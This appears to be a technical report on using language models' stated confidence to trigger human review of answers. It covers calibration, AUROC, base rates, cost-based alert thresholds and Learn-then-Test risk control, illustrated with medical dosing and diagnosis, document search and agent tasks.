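| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC | Answers with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy of those answers |
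|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| MetaMedQA | GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| PubMedQA | Jev | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| PubMedQA | GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| DiagnosisArena | Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 | 17.3% | 75.9% |
| DiagnosisArena | GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 71.1% | 91.1% |

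On the examination questions, GPT-6 Sol's average confidence was 97%, but it got 83% right. About 4% of its answers had a confidence between 80% and 90%, and only 41% of these were right, so someone who read "85%" on a screen would be badly misled. An alert on these answers would still be useful, because most of them were wrong.

With an alert threshold of 0.90, GPT-6 Sol would trigger 93 alerts on the examination questions. Of these, 57 would be for real errors, and another 180 errors would go unflagged. Jev would trigger 647 alerts, which would catch 298 of its 346 errors. This doesn't make Jev the better choice, because both models were right about 94% of the time on the most confident half or so of their answers. GPT-6 Sol made up for its weaker confidence signal by making fewer errors, but it would need a threshold well above 0.90.

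Jev and GPT-6 Sol had similar calibration errors on the diagnostic cases, and the difference could be due to chance, but their AUROCs differed widely. Jev's answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong about one time in four, compared with one in eleven for GPT-6 Sol. A hospital that compared only the calibration errors would miss this difference.

GPT-6 Sol's token probabilities, taken with reasoning switched off, did worse than the confidence it stated. On the research abstracts, the AUROC was 0.56 for token probabilities and 0.79 for stated confidence. On the diagnostic cases, it was 0.67 for token probabilities and 0.73 for stated confidence. Token probabilities were also worse calibrated on both sets.

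Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each model only once, with a single prompt. The questions and answers were public before either model came out, so the models may have been trained on some of them. If so, they could be less accurate on new cases.

### Questions with no correct answer

Most of GPT-6 Sol's errors on MetaMedQA came from questions it should have declined to answer. The set includes 162 questions whose correct response is "I don't know or cannot answer", including 100 about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol got 148 of the 162 wrong, which is 62% of all its errors. On the 1,096 questions with a correct medical option, it was right 94.6% of the time. Its calibration error on well-posed questions is therefore probably much smaller than its overall calibration error.

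Jev did little better, choosing "I don't know" for 10.5% of the 162 questions, compared with 8.6% for GPT-6 Sol. The prompt didn't warn that some questions might be unanswerable. In an earlier test that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, the older GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of such questions with an ordinary prompt and for 44% to 52% with prompts that did. Deployers can easily try such a warning.

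Tahermazandarani and colleagues made the 500 entrance-examination questions they had used to measure calibration unanswerable by replacing each correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing this option as abstaining and any other choice as wrong.

| Model | Abstained | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.69 | 18.6% |
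| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.86 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.87 | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 0.97 | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 1.00 | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained only half as often as GPT-4o, but it gave confident wrong answers much less often. Its average confidence fell from 0.81 on the original questions to 0.69 on the altered ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.91 to 0.86. An alert for confidence below 0.8 would flag about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers on the altered questions and about 31% of GPT-4o's, so a deployer who looked only at abstention rates would underrate GPT-5. The same threshold would probably raise many false alarms on ordinary questions, where GPT-5's average confidence is barely above 0.8. The two small open-weight models stayed almost fully confident, so a threshold on their stated confidence would catch very little.

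The abstention rates may understate how often models detect that the right option is missing. Removing that option doesn't remove any information about the patient, so "insufficient information" is an odd description of the problem. MetaMedQA also has questions whose correct response is "None of the above", and GPT-6 Sol chose it for 74% of them.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also kept the answer options the same and added warnings, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's confidence stayed between 0.80 and 0.81, and GPT-4o's fell by about 0.01. The researchers consider this a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the cases hadn't changed and accuracy stayed about the same, so there was little reason for GPT-5's confidence to fall. The result is more worrying for GPT-4o, which was already overconfident.

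### Differences between models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well 15 models state their confidence. Each model, all of them older than GPT-6, answered the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times. The questions cover physical puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers keep the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

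They scored the models with the Brier score:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, while a right one adds 0.01. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

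Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, at 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser's 0.1875, although all five got more than half the questions right. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't report an AUROC, but some arithmetic gives an idea of the discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of the questions right. If it had stated 76% confidence every time, it would have had no discrimination and scored 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18. Its actual score was much lower, which is better, so its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to a useful extent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 55% right and would have scored about 0.25 by always stating 55%, which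 is better than it scored with its varying confidence.

This may overstate how well the better models would do on a hospital ward. A quarter of the questions are ones nobody could be expected to answer, and recognising those is probably easier than recognising a wrong dose.

Within each generation, the larger model had the better score. A hospital that moves to a cheaper model in the same family should therefore test the confidence signal again, even if the cheaper model is accurate enough. GPT-5 did worse at its lowest reasoning setting than at its standard one (0.141 against 0.117), and the highest setting brought no further gain. Newer models aren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models.

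If a model's confidence scores rank its answers poorly, adjusting the percentages won't fix the ranking, but training the model sometimes can. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave models clinical cases with different parts of the record missing. Before a model answered, they measured the probability it gave to answering rather than asking for more information. They then trained the model to make this probability match how often it was right with that evidence.

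One dataset consists of real emergency admissions with four possible abdominal diseases. For Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, the untrained signal had a Brier score of 0.219 and an AUROC of 0.686. Fitting a curve to convert the signal into better percentages lowered the Brier score to 0.124, but the AUROC stayed at 0.686. Training lowered the Brier score to 0.105 and raised the AUROC to 0.844. Training changes the model's parameters, so a hospital that rents a closed model usually can't use this method.

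### When every sample agrees

Checking whether samples agree doesn't catch a mistake that the model repeats in every sample. This happened on 100 of the 746 licensing questions with unanimous answers. Wang, Wang and Yang built a system called ProbeGuard to deal with such cases.

All eight answers matched on 59% of the questions in the whole set, so unanimous votes are common. How often they are wrong depends heavily on the questions. The share of unanimous answers that were wrong was 13.4% on the licensing questions, 17.7% and 22.3% on two other medical sets, and 79% on a set of expert-level questions. A hospital can't assume that eight matching answers are as reliable in oncology as in routine dosing.

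Letting the model look up evidence and try again doesn't solve the problem by itself. When its eight answers disagree, the system that ProbeGuard monitors retrieves documents and generates eight new ones, stopping when they all agree or after eight rounds. Most questions therefore end with a unanimous vote, and the final level of agreement had an AUROC of only 0.51. The number of rounds was more informative, and a deployer that saves only the final vote loses this information. When all eight answers agreed immediately, 13.4% were wrong, but when agreement took until the fourth round, 58.2% were wrong.

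For answers that agreed immediately, ProbeGuard first compares the reasons given. The idea is that eight answers based on real knowledge should cite the same mechanism, while a misconception may produce a different made-up justification each time. The software takes the concluding claim from each explanation, and a small language model estimates how strongly each pair of claims support each other. The average of these estimates is the signal. It helped little on the licensing questions and about as little on a second set of questions (AUROC 0.61).

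ProbeGuard then repeats the question with documents that might contradict the answer, and uses the share of new answers that match the original as the signal. This signal's AUROC was 0.64 on two sets and 0.73 on the third. Combining it with the comparison of reasons gave 0.69 on the licensing questions, and adding token probabilities raised this to 0.73.

Wang, Wang and Yang checked whether the model was giving in to pressure. When they told it to play devil's advocate but gave it no documents, none of the 746 majority answers changed. Irrelevant documents changed 1% of the wrong answers. With the contradicting documents and a neutral instruction, 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones changed. So the content of the documents mattered, not just the request to reconsider.

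In absolute numbers, though, the neutral version changed about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones. If each change raised an alert, about a third of the alerts would point to a real error, well above the base rate of 13.4%, but they would miss 88 of the 100 errors. The full system also uses these scores to set a threshold with a statistical limit on the error rate, as explained in the next section.

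The study tested only three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. One of them, Llama 3.1, changed 54% of its wrong unanimous answers but also as many as 28% of its right ones. The study didn't test larger models, which might be better at telling a good objection from a bad one or might defend their mistakes more successfully.

### Searching through documents

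Many assistants now search files and use other tools before they answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on 41 questions about a collection of invented finance and insurance documents. One question was whether a fund may add to a position. To answer it, a model had to find the fund's current value and the relevant limit in its investment rules. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full collection, stating its confidence from 0 to 100.

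When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 reported 90 or more for 97 answers, with an average of 94.5, and 95% of them were right. Of the 20 answers it scored between 80 and 89, only 65% were right. Fable 5's scores were therefore better calibrated at 90 and above, and more useful for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right.

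The table shows how an alert threshold of 90 would perform on the full collection. It includes Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because that model's confidence was the most useful of the three.

| Model | Accuracy of answers at 90 or more | Alerts (answers below 90) | Errors flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Fable 5 | 89% | 37 | 14 | 9 |
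| Qwen3.8-Max | 93% | 47 | 27 | 5 |

Fable 5 also gave four answers without a usable confidence number, and all four were wrong. A deployer should treat a missing number as a reason for an alert.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, running out of search budget was a more useful warning sign than low stated confidence. When the budget ran out, the model had to answer with what it had found. It was right on 44% of those 25 answers, compared with 88% of the rest. An alert whenever the budget ran out would have flagged 14 of its 26 errors, compared with 4 for the confidence threshold. The gap in accuracy was smaller for Fable 5 (72% against 87%), so this alert wouldn't work equally well for every model.

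These figures probably overstate the overconfidence. The grading software marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". With the original grading and the full collection, 72% of wrong answers from the six models had a confidence of 80 or more. After a provisional regrading, the share fell to about 50%. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. Sánchez declines to rank the models by accuracy because most of the differences could be due to chance. But grading errors are unlikely to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence above 90 and Qwen3.8-Max did not.

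### Confidence in the middle of a task

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, and a warning is most useful before it has finished. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports experiments in which agents stated at every step the chance that the whole task would succeed. In one experiment, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B had up to 50 steps to do chores in a simulated household, and it succeeded in 51% of 512 runs.

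The model's stated chance of success was on average 12 percentage points too low during the first ten steps and 42 points too high during the last ten. Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident throughout, by 30 points early on and 83 points late.

Part of the explanation is that successful runs tend to finish early. An agent that is still working at step 45 has usually gone wrong, but these models didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect that. The number of steps taken was a better signal than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.76 versus 0.53 for Qwen and 0.77 versus 0.29 for Llama. Llama tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

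Adjusting Llama's percentages brought its calibration error to almost zero by giving nearly every step the same low chance of success. The adjusted numbers were right on average, but the AUROC rose only to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, so they were no use for deciding which run to stop.

Confidence in individual actions didn't help much either. In the Qwen runs that contained a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through, on average. The model's average confidence in that action was 86%, but only 10% of those runs succeeded. A monitor would have had to notice the mistake another way, such as by checking the action's result.

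Late overconfidence also appeared in a larger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions that required searching for and combining facts, with a limit of six steps. It got 72% right but was overconfident at every step, by 25 points early on and 61 points late. The late figure comes from only 13 measurements. On this task, the number of steps predicted success no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), and the model's stated confidence ranked runs by likely success more accurately.

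None of these tasks was medical or financial, and the best signal varied by task. But counting steps takes almost no effort, so a deployer can compare how well step count and the agent's stated confidence perform on its own tasks. If an agent usually reconciles a patient's medication list in eight steps, a run that reaches step 20 is probably worth checking, however confident the agent says it is.

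### Sorting answers or approving them

There is fairly good evidence that confidence can help a team decide which answers to check first. On the 915 diagnostic cases, GPT-6 Sol gave 264 answers with a confidence below 0.9, and these answers included 103 of its 161 errors. A team that checked 264 answers at random would expect to find about 46 errors.

A model's confidence estimates can rank problems usefully even when the percentages are far off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems and estimate its chance of solving each one. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The average estimate was 62%, but the model solved only 9 problems (10%), and the calibration error was 0.51. The AUROC was still 0.71, and the model solved 24% of the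 17 problems with the highest estimates, compared with 7% of the others. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes, but a mathematician with limited time would do better to start with the problems the model rated highest.

Using high confidence as a reason to skip checking an answer is much harder to justify. Of GPT-6 Sol's diagnoses with a confidence of 0.9 or more, 58 of 651 (9%) were wrong. On the examination questions, about 6% of its answers were wrong even in the half where it was most confident. A hospital would be unlikely to accept such error rates for doses that nobody checks. A stricter threshold could lower them, but errors that a model repeats in every sample or states with full confidence may remain at any threshold.

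The two uses also need different amounts of local data. To sort a queue, a hospital only needs to know that errors are more common near the top, which a few hundred checked answers can show. To approve answers automatically, it needs a reliable estimate of how often high-confidence answers are wrong for each important kind of question. If the true rate is 1%, 300 checked high-confidence answers would contain about three errors, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

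## Where should the alert threshold be set?

The hospital's software raises an alert when the confidence signal falls below 0.70. A higher threshold would catch more wrong doses but also cause more false alarms. The best setting depends on how often the assistant is wrong, how much harm an error does, and how likely the pharmacist is to find the error after an alert.

### The base rate

The monitor in the earlier 1,000-answer example flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones (a specificity of 90%). When 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, about 30% of its alerts are for real errors. If the hospital switches to a better model that gets only 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, the monitor flags 8 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 correct answers. Only 8 of its 107 alerts, or 7.5%, are then for real errors.

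The general formula comes from Bayes' rule:

PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

Here PPV is the positive predictive value, s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and b is the base rate. The table applies the formula to 1,000 answers.

| Base rate | Errors flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
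| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 2 |

As the assistant improves, each alert is therefore less likely to mark a real error. When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, errors fall by 80% but alerts fall by only 21%, because most alerts were on correct answers. Pharmacists used to find a mistake in about one of every three alerts, and now find one in every thirteen. Patients are still safer, since the error rate among answers without an alert falls from 1.2% to 0.2%. But to bring the positive predictive value back to 30% while still catching 80% of errors, the monitor would have to flag only 1.9% of correct answers instead of 10%.

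The calculation assumes that the monitor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the model changes. They may not, especially if the monitor relies on sampling and the remaining errors are mostly ones the model repeats across samples.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) examines the same problem in language models that check whether the references in a scientific paper are real. About 54% of the references in its main test set were faulty. GPT-5.1 flagged 84% of those and 41% of the valid ones, so about 71% of its flags were right. If only 2% of references were faulty, 4% of its flags would be right. Letting the model search databases raised the share of faulty references it flagged to 97%, but also raised the share of valid ones it flagged to 48%, so about 4% of its flags would still be right if 2% of references were faulty.

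Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the faulty references but flagged 5% of the valid ones. At the same 2% base rate, about 16% of its flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the rate of false flags limits the use of these checkers more than the share of errors they catch does. Deployers should be careful with positive predictive values from published tests, because test sets often contain a far higher share of errors than real work does. The base rate matters in the same way for the brain-scan monitor in the next section.

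*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this problem the base-rate trap. Requiring stronger evidence for each alert makes alerts more reliable, but a very strict requirement leaves almost none. A deployer therefore needs a way to decide how unreliable an alert can be and still be worth raising.

### Weighing a review against an error

An alert doesn't have to be right most of the time to be useful. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the loss that catching it averts, and k the cost of a review. Without an alert, the expected loss is p × L. With an alert, the deployer pays k for the review and still bears the loss from errors the reviewer misses, which is p × (1 − d) × L on average. The alert is worth raising when

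k + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > k

The threshold for p is therefore k / (d × L).

Suppose a review takes $4 of a pharmacist's time, an uncaught wrong dose costs $400 on average, and pharmacists catch half of the errors they review. The threshold for the probability of error is then 4 / (0.5 × 400) = 2%. If the confidence signal is well calibrated, the software should raise an alert whenever confidence falls below 0.98.

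If the pharmacists are rushed and catch only one error in five, the threshold rises to 4 / (0.2 × 400) = 5%, and the software should raise an alert only when confidence is below 0.95. Each review now averts less harm, so fewer reviews are worth their cost. Improving the reviews may help more than sending more alerts. For an answer with a 5% chance of error, raising d from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the expected loss averted from $4 to $10.

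With these costs, an alert can be worth raising even if it is usually false. At a base rate of 1%, 7.5% of the example monitor's alerts are right. If pharmacists catch half of the errors, the average alert prevents $15 in losses and costs $4 to review. But the alerts stop paying for themselves if pharmacists catch less than about 13% of the errors they review. At a base rate of 5%, that threshold falls to about 3%. So when the assistant makes fewer errors, reviewers must catch a larger share of them for the alerts to be worthwhile, but reviewers who see mostly false alarms may become less attentive.

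The rule also gives a way to check an existing threshold. If the hospital's signal is calibrated, a threshold of 0.70 means that it accepts up to a 30% chance of error without an alert. With k = 4 and d = 0.5, that threshold would be right only if an uncaught wrong dose cost about $27. A hospital that thinks an uncaught wrong dose costs more should raise the threshold or check how often the assistant is wrong when the signal is 0.70.

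*Confidence Is Not a Promise* derives the same rule for a reviewer who catches every error, which gives a threshold of k / L, or 1% in the example. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the standard textbook version, in which acting causes a loss only when it was unnecessary. The threshold is the loss from acting unnecessarily divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act. For alerts, it seems more realistic to count the reviewer's time whether or not the alert was needed, and to allow for reviewers who miss errors.

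The simple rule leaves out the harm a false alarm can do. Suppose a pharmacist who reviews a correct dose changes it to a wrong one 1% of the time. The alert is then worth raising when p × 0.5 × 400 > 4 + (1 − p) × 0.01 × 400, and the threshold rises from 2% to 3.9%.

False alerts can do harm when software acts on them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested what happens when a monitor flags a step in a model's reasoning and inserts a marker of uncertainty. For Llama 3.1 8B, false flags damaged sound reasoning so much that 56% to 59% of flags had to be right before the intervention helped overall. In another case, the intervention could help even if more than 70% of flags were wrong.

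A threshold chosen to maximise a standard accuracy measure, such as F1, can be very different from the one this rule gives. F1 gives roughly equal weight to wrong answers that pass and correct answers that go to review. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* chose a threshold for Jev by maximising F1 and tested it on 1,000 Portuguese requests. Only 28 answers went to a person, 14 of which were wrong, and another 39 wrong answers passed without review. This threshold would be a poor choice wherever an error is much worse than an extra review.

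### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

The cost rule compares p with a specific number, so p has to be about right. On the medical examination questions, GPT-6 Sol's average confidence implied a 3% chance of error, but 17% of its answers were wrong. With a 5% threshold, software that set p to 3% would raise no alert, even though a review would avert a loss of about $14 at d = 0.2.

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a screening example of how overconfidence can undermine an alert threshold. Missing a case counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, so patients should get follow-up when their estimated risk is above one third. One group has a true risk of 40%, but an overconfident model estimates it at 22.9%, so the group gets no follow-up. With accurate estimates, using this threshold instead of the usual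 one half would reduce expected loss by 17%. With the overconfident model, the lower threshold provides none of that benefit.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* measured the losses from poor calibration for Jev and Laya, an open-weight model that also returns a probability for each option. When one error counted as much as ten reviews, the rule set the confidence threshold at 0.90. At this threshold, Jev's errors and reviews together were equivalent to 0.25 reviews per answer, close to the 0.23 from a threshold fitted to checked answers. The total was 0.99 for the multilingual version of Laya, which was less accurate and more overconfident. That is about the same as having a person review everything. Adjusting its probabilities lowered the total to 0.79.

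When one error counted as much as 100 reviews, the unadjusted version of Laya had an average loss equal to 3.04 reviews per answer, compared with 1 for reviewing everything. The adjustment reduced the loss to 1.28, but the hospital would still have done better to ignore the confidence signal and check every answer.

A deployer can't assume that calibration errors go in the same direction on every task. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that Jev's average confidence in the option it chose was higher than its accuracy on 20 of 22 datasets. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev was systematically underconfident on questions that required applying a stated policy, such as setting the priority of a customer's complaint. An underconfident signal triggers reviews that aren't worth doing. The same paper found that when some errors mattered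 more than others, acting on Jev's probabilities could give worse results than taking its top answer.

One solution is to ignore the stated percentages and choose the threshold using checked local answers. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* tuned a separate threshold for each question on 1,000 examples, which closed much of the performance gap seen with a fixed threshold of 0.5. But a fitted threshold can be unreliable if the examples contain few errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested a version of Laya trained further on local data. When an error was counted as equal to 100 reviews, the average loss per answer was equivalent to 0.90 reviews with a fitted threshold and 0.59 with the cost rule.

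Good calibration isn't enough either. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting a small medical model to state its confidence in its answers about images. One method had a calibration error of only 0.050 but an AUROC of 0.693, because it gave most answers a confidence close to the average accuracy. Another had a calibration error of 0.184 and an AUROC of 0.926. The second is probably the better starting point for alerts.

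### Selective risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows the coverage and selective risk at each possible threshold. To draw one, a deployer sorts a set of checked answers from highest to lowest confidence and calculates both values at each threshold. The table gives five points on such a curve for 1,000 invented dosing answers, assuming that the hospital withholds every answer with an alert.

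| Alert when confidence is below | Answers given | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 9 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 32 | 90% | 3.6% |
| No alerts | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5.0% |

If the hospital can accept a 2.5% error rate among the answers it gives, a threshold of 0.80 gives the most coverage. A better signal would lower the left part of the curve, so the hospital could answer more questions at the same error rate. A useless signal would produce a flat line at 5%.

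The hospital can use the same table to apply the cost rule without assuming that the confidence percentages are accurate. Raising the alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 200 reviews, of which 11 (5.5%) are of wrong answers. Raising it again to 0.95 adds another 200 reviews, of which 5 (2.5%) are of wrong answers. If pharmacists catch half of the errors they review, the cost rule requires a rate above 2%, so both increases are worthwhile. If they catch one in five, the rule requires a rate above 5%, so the hospital should stop at 0.90.

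Treating the confidence as a probability would have led to thresholds of 0.98 and 0.95 instead. Because this signal is underconfident, the hospital would have paid to review answers that were safer than their confidence suggested.

Raising the threshold can add false alarms but never remove them, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes for monitors that check a text while a model is writing it. Selective risk, however, can rise or fall as the threshold goes up. Suppose that 3 of the 4 errors above 0.95 are among the 50 most confident answers, perhaps because the model learned an outdated dose and is very confident in it. If the hospital raised the threshold until only those 50 answers passed, selective risk would rise from 1% to 6%. Wang and colleagues point out that a procedure for choosing thresholds has to allow for this.

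Choosing the threshold directly from the table is also a problem, because the 20 errors among 800 answers give only an estimate of the error rate. The true rate might be 2% or 3.5%. If the hospital picks the lowest threshold that appears to meet its limit, it tends to pick one that had slightly fewer errors in this sample by chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* argues that such a threshold will meet the limit on new data only about half of the time.

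### Learn-then-Test calibration

Learn-then-Test is a way to choose a threshold that allows for luck in the sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis that the data must rule out. The hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that its true selective risk is above the limit. A deployer would go through these steps:

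1. Choose a limit on selective risk, such as 10%, and a total error allowance, such as 5%. The allowance is the largest acceptable chance that the procedure approves any unsafe threshold.
2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at whether the answers are right.
3. Collect a calibration set of questions like those the assistant will receive, and have people check the answers.
4. For each candidate, count the answers at or above the threshold and the errors among them.
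5. Calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. This probability is the p-value.
6. Divide the error allowance by the number of candidates, and approve each candidate whose p-value is no higher than the result.
7. Use the approved threshold that lets the assistant answer the most questions. If no candidate passes, the assistant shouldn't answer without review.

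The calibration set is only used to choose a threshold, so the procedure doesn't change the confidence percentages.

Suppose the hospital tests five candidate thresholds, with a 10% risk limit and a total error allowance of 5%. Each candidate gets an allowance of 1%. At one candidate threshold, the assistant answers 100 of the calibration questions and gets e of them wrong. The p-value is the chance of e or fewer errors in 100 answers when each has a 10% chance of being wrong:

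p-value = Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(100, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ

C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the 100 answers are wrong. With three errors, the p-value is 0.8%, so the threshold passes. With four errors, it is 2.4%, so the threshold fails, even though the observed error rate of 4% is well below the 10% limit. With a larger sample, the observed rate can be closer to the limit. For example, with 1,000 answered questions, a threshold could pass with about 77 errors, a rate of 7.7%.

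Dividing the allowance equally is simple, but it makes each test harder to pass than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, in which the deployer starts with the candidate most likely to be safe, usually the strictest, and moves towards the least strict. Each test can use the full 5%, but the deployer must stop at the first failure. A candidate could then pass with at most four errors in 100, because five errors give a p-value of 5.8%.

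The guarantee doesn't require the confidence signal to be calibrated or even good. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes risk control as holding regardless of the model's quality or the data's distribution. With a poor signal, fewer thresholds pass, so the assistant answers fewer questions. But the calibration questions must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the later ones.

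*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compares ways of setting thresholds for tasks such as letting harmless messages through while blocking harmful ones. Simpler methods, such as trusting the model's probability and setting the threshold equal to the acceptable risk, exceeded the risk limit in about half of the settings. Learn-then-Test exceeded it in 7.8% of them, within the 10% allowed.

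*Confidence Is Not a Promise* repeatedly drew random calibration samples and checked how often each method chose a threshold that missed the accuracy target. Choosing the threshold by the observed error rate missed the target too often in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn-then-Test did so in none. On newly collected questions, Learn-then-Test's guarantee failed in two of six cases, possibly because the new questions differed from the old ones.

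Learn-then-Test lets Jev decide fewer cases. With a target of 99% accuracy on the Portuguese requests, Jev decided 338 of 1,000 cases on average under Learn-then-Test, compared with 848 when the threshold was chosen by the observed rate. With a target of 95%, which Jev nearly met without any monitoring, the figures were 974 and 993. A very strict target also requires many checked answers. For a closely related method, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* calculates that supporting a promise of 95% accuracy requires at least 58 answers above the threshold, all correct. The minimum rises to 298 for 99% and 597 for 99.5%.

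### Moving a threshold to a new site

A hospital might hope to reuse a threshold that worked elsewhere. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested how well nine confidence signals transfer to medical images, using five open-weight models that answer questions about images. Four of the signals were probes trained on 20,000 questions about ordinary photographs. The medical questions came from three datasets, including SLAKE (X-rays and scans) and PATH-VQA (pathology slides).

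Without any local labels (answers that someone has marked right or wrong), a site could only use a fixed threshold such as 0.8. In tests of this approach with two of the probes, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong in 12 of the 28 cases where the threshold accepted any. In the worst case, 72% were wrong. A site with no labels could not tell whether its own error rate was low.

Next, they kept the signals unchanged but used about 1,000 local SLAKE questions to set the threshold by Learn-then-Test. With the five models' results combined, the best signal allowed 11.5% of SLAKE answers through without review at a 20% error limit. On PATH-VQA, no signal allowed any answers through, even with about 3,000 labelled questions. At a 10% limit, no combined result passed on any dataset, and at 5% nothing passed for any individual model either.

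More answers were let through when the researchers used some of the local labels to improve the signal. With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, one probe let through 6.8% of answers when they used all the labels to set its threshold, and 37.6% when they used half to retrain it on medical images and half to set the threshold. On PATH-VQA, retraining the same probe with 2,500 labels raised the share of answers let through from zero to 11.4%.

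The combined figures understate what a hospital could do with one good model. With the best untrained or transferred signal, each of the three most accurate models on SLAKE could answer 48% to 55% of questions without review. Retraining wasn't always the best use of labels. With 500 labelled questions, Qwen3-VL-8B could answer 48.7% of questions without review if all the labels were used to set the threshold, but 5.1% if half were used for retraining. A hospital with a few hundred labels and a strong signal should probably use them to set the threshold first.

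AUROC and calibration error didn't predict which signal would do best. On GMAI-MMBench, the third dataset, two signals had almost the same AUROC (0.627 and 0.625), but one let through 2.1% of answers and the other 7.1%. A signal's performance depends on how many errors remain among the most confident answers, and a single number for the whole dataset can hide this.

The guarantee held up well as long as the new questions resembled the labelled ones. Across all amounts of labelled data, thresholds chosen by the observed error rate exceeded the 20% limit in 409 of 778 cases. Thresholds that passed Learn-then-Test exceeded it in 1 of 210 cases, and only slightly.

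It is easy to overcount the labels. Each question had answers from five models, and the models tended to fail on the same questions. When the five answers were treated as independent, the threshold for one probe let through 26.9% of SLAKE answers instead of 6.0% and failed to keep the error rate below 20%. The same problem can arise if a hospital counts ten questions about one patient as ten independent cases. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and when Khanmohammadi and colleagues allowed for that, the transferred signals let through no answers, while the retrained probe still let through 30.6%.

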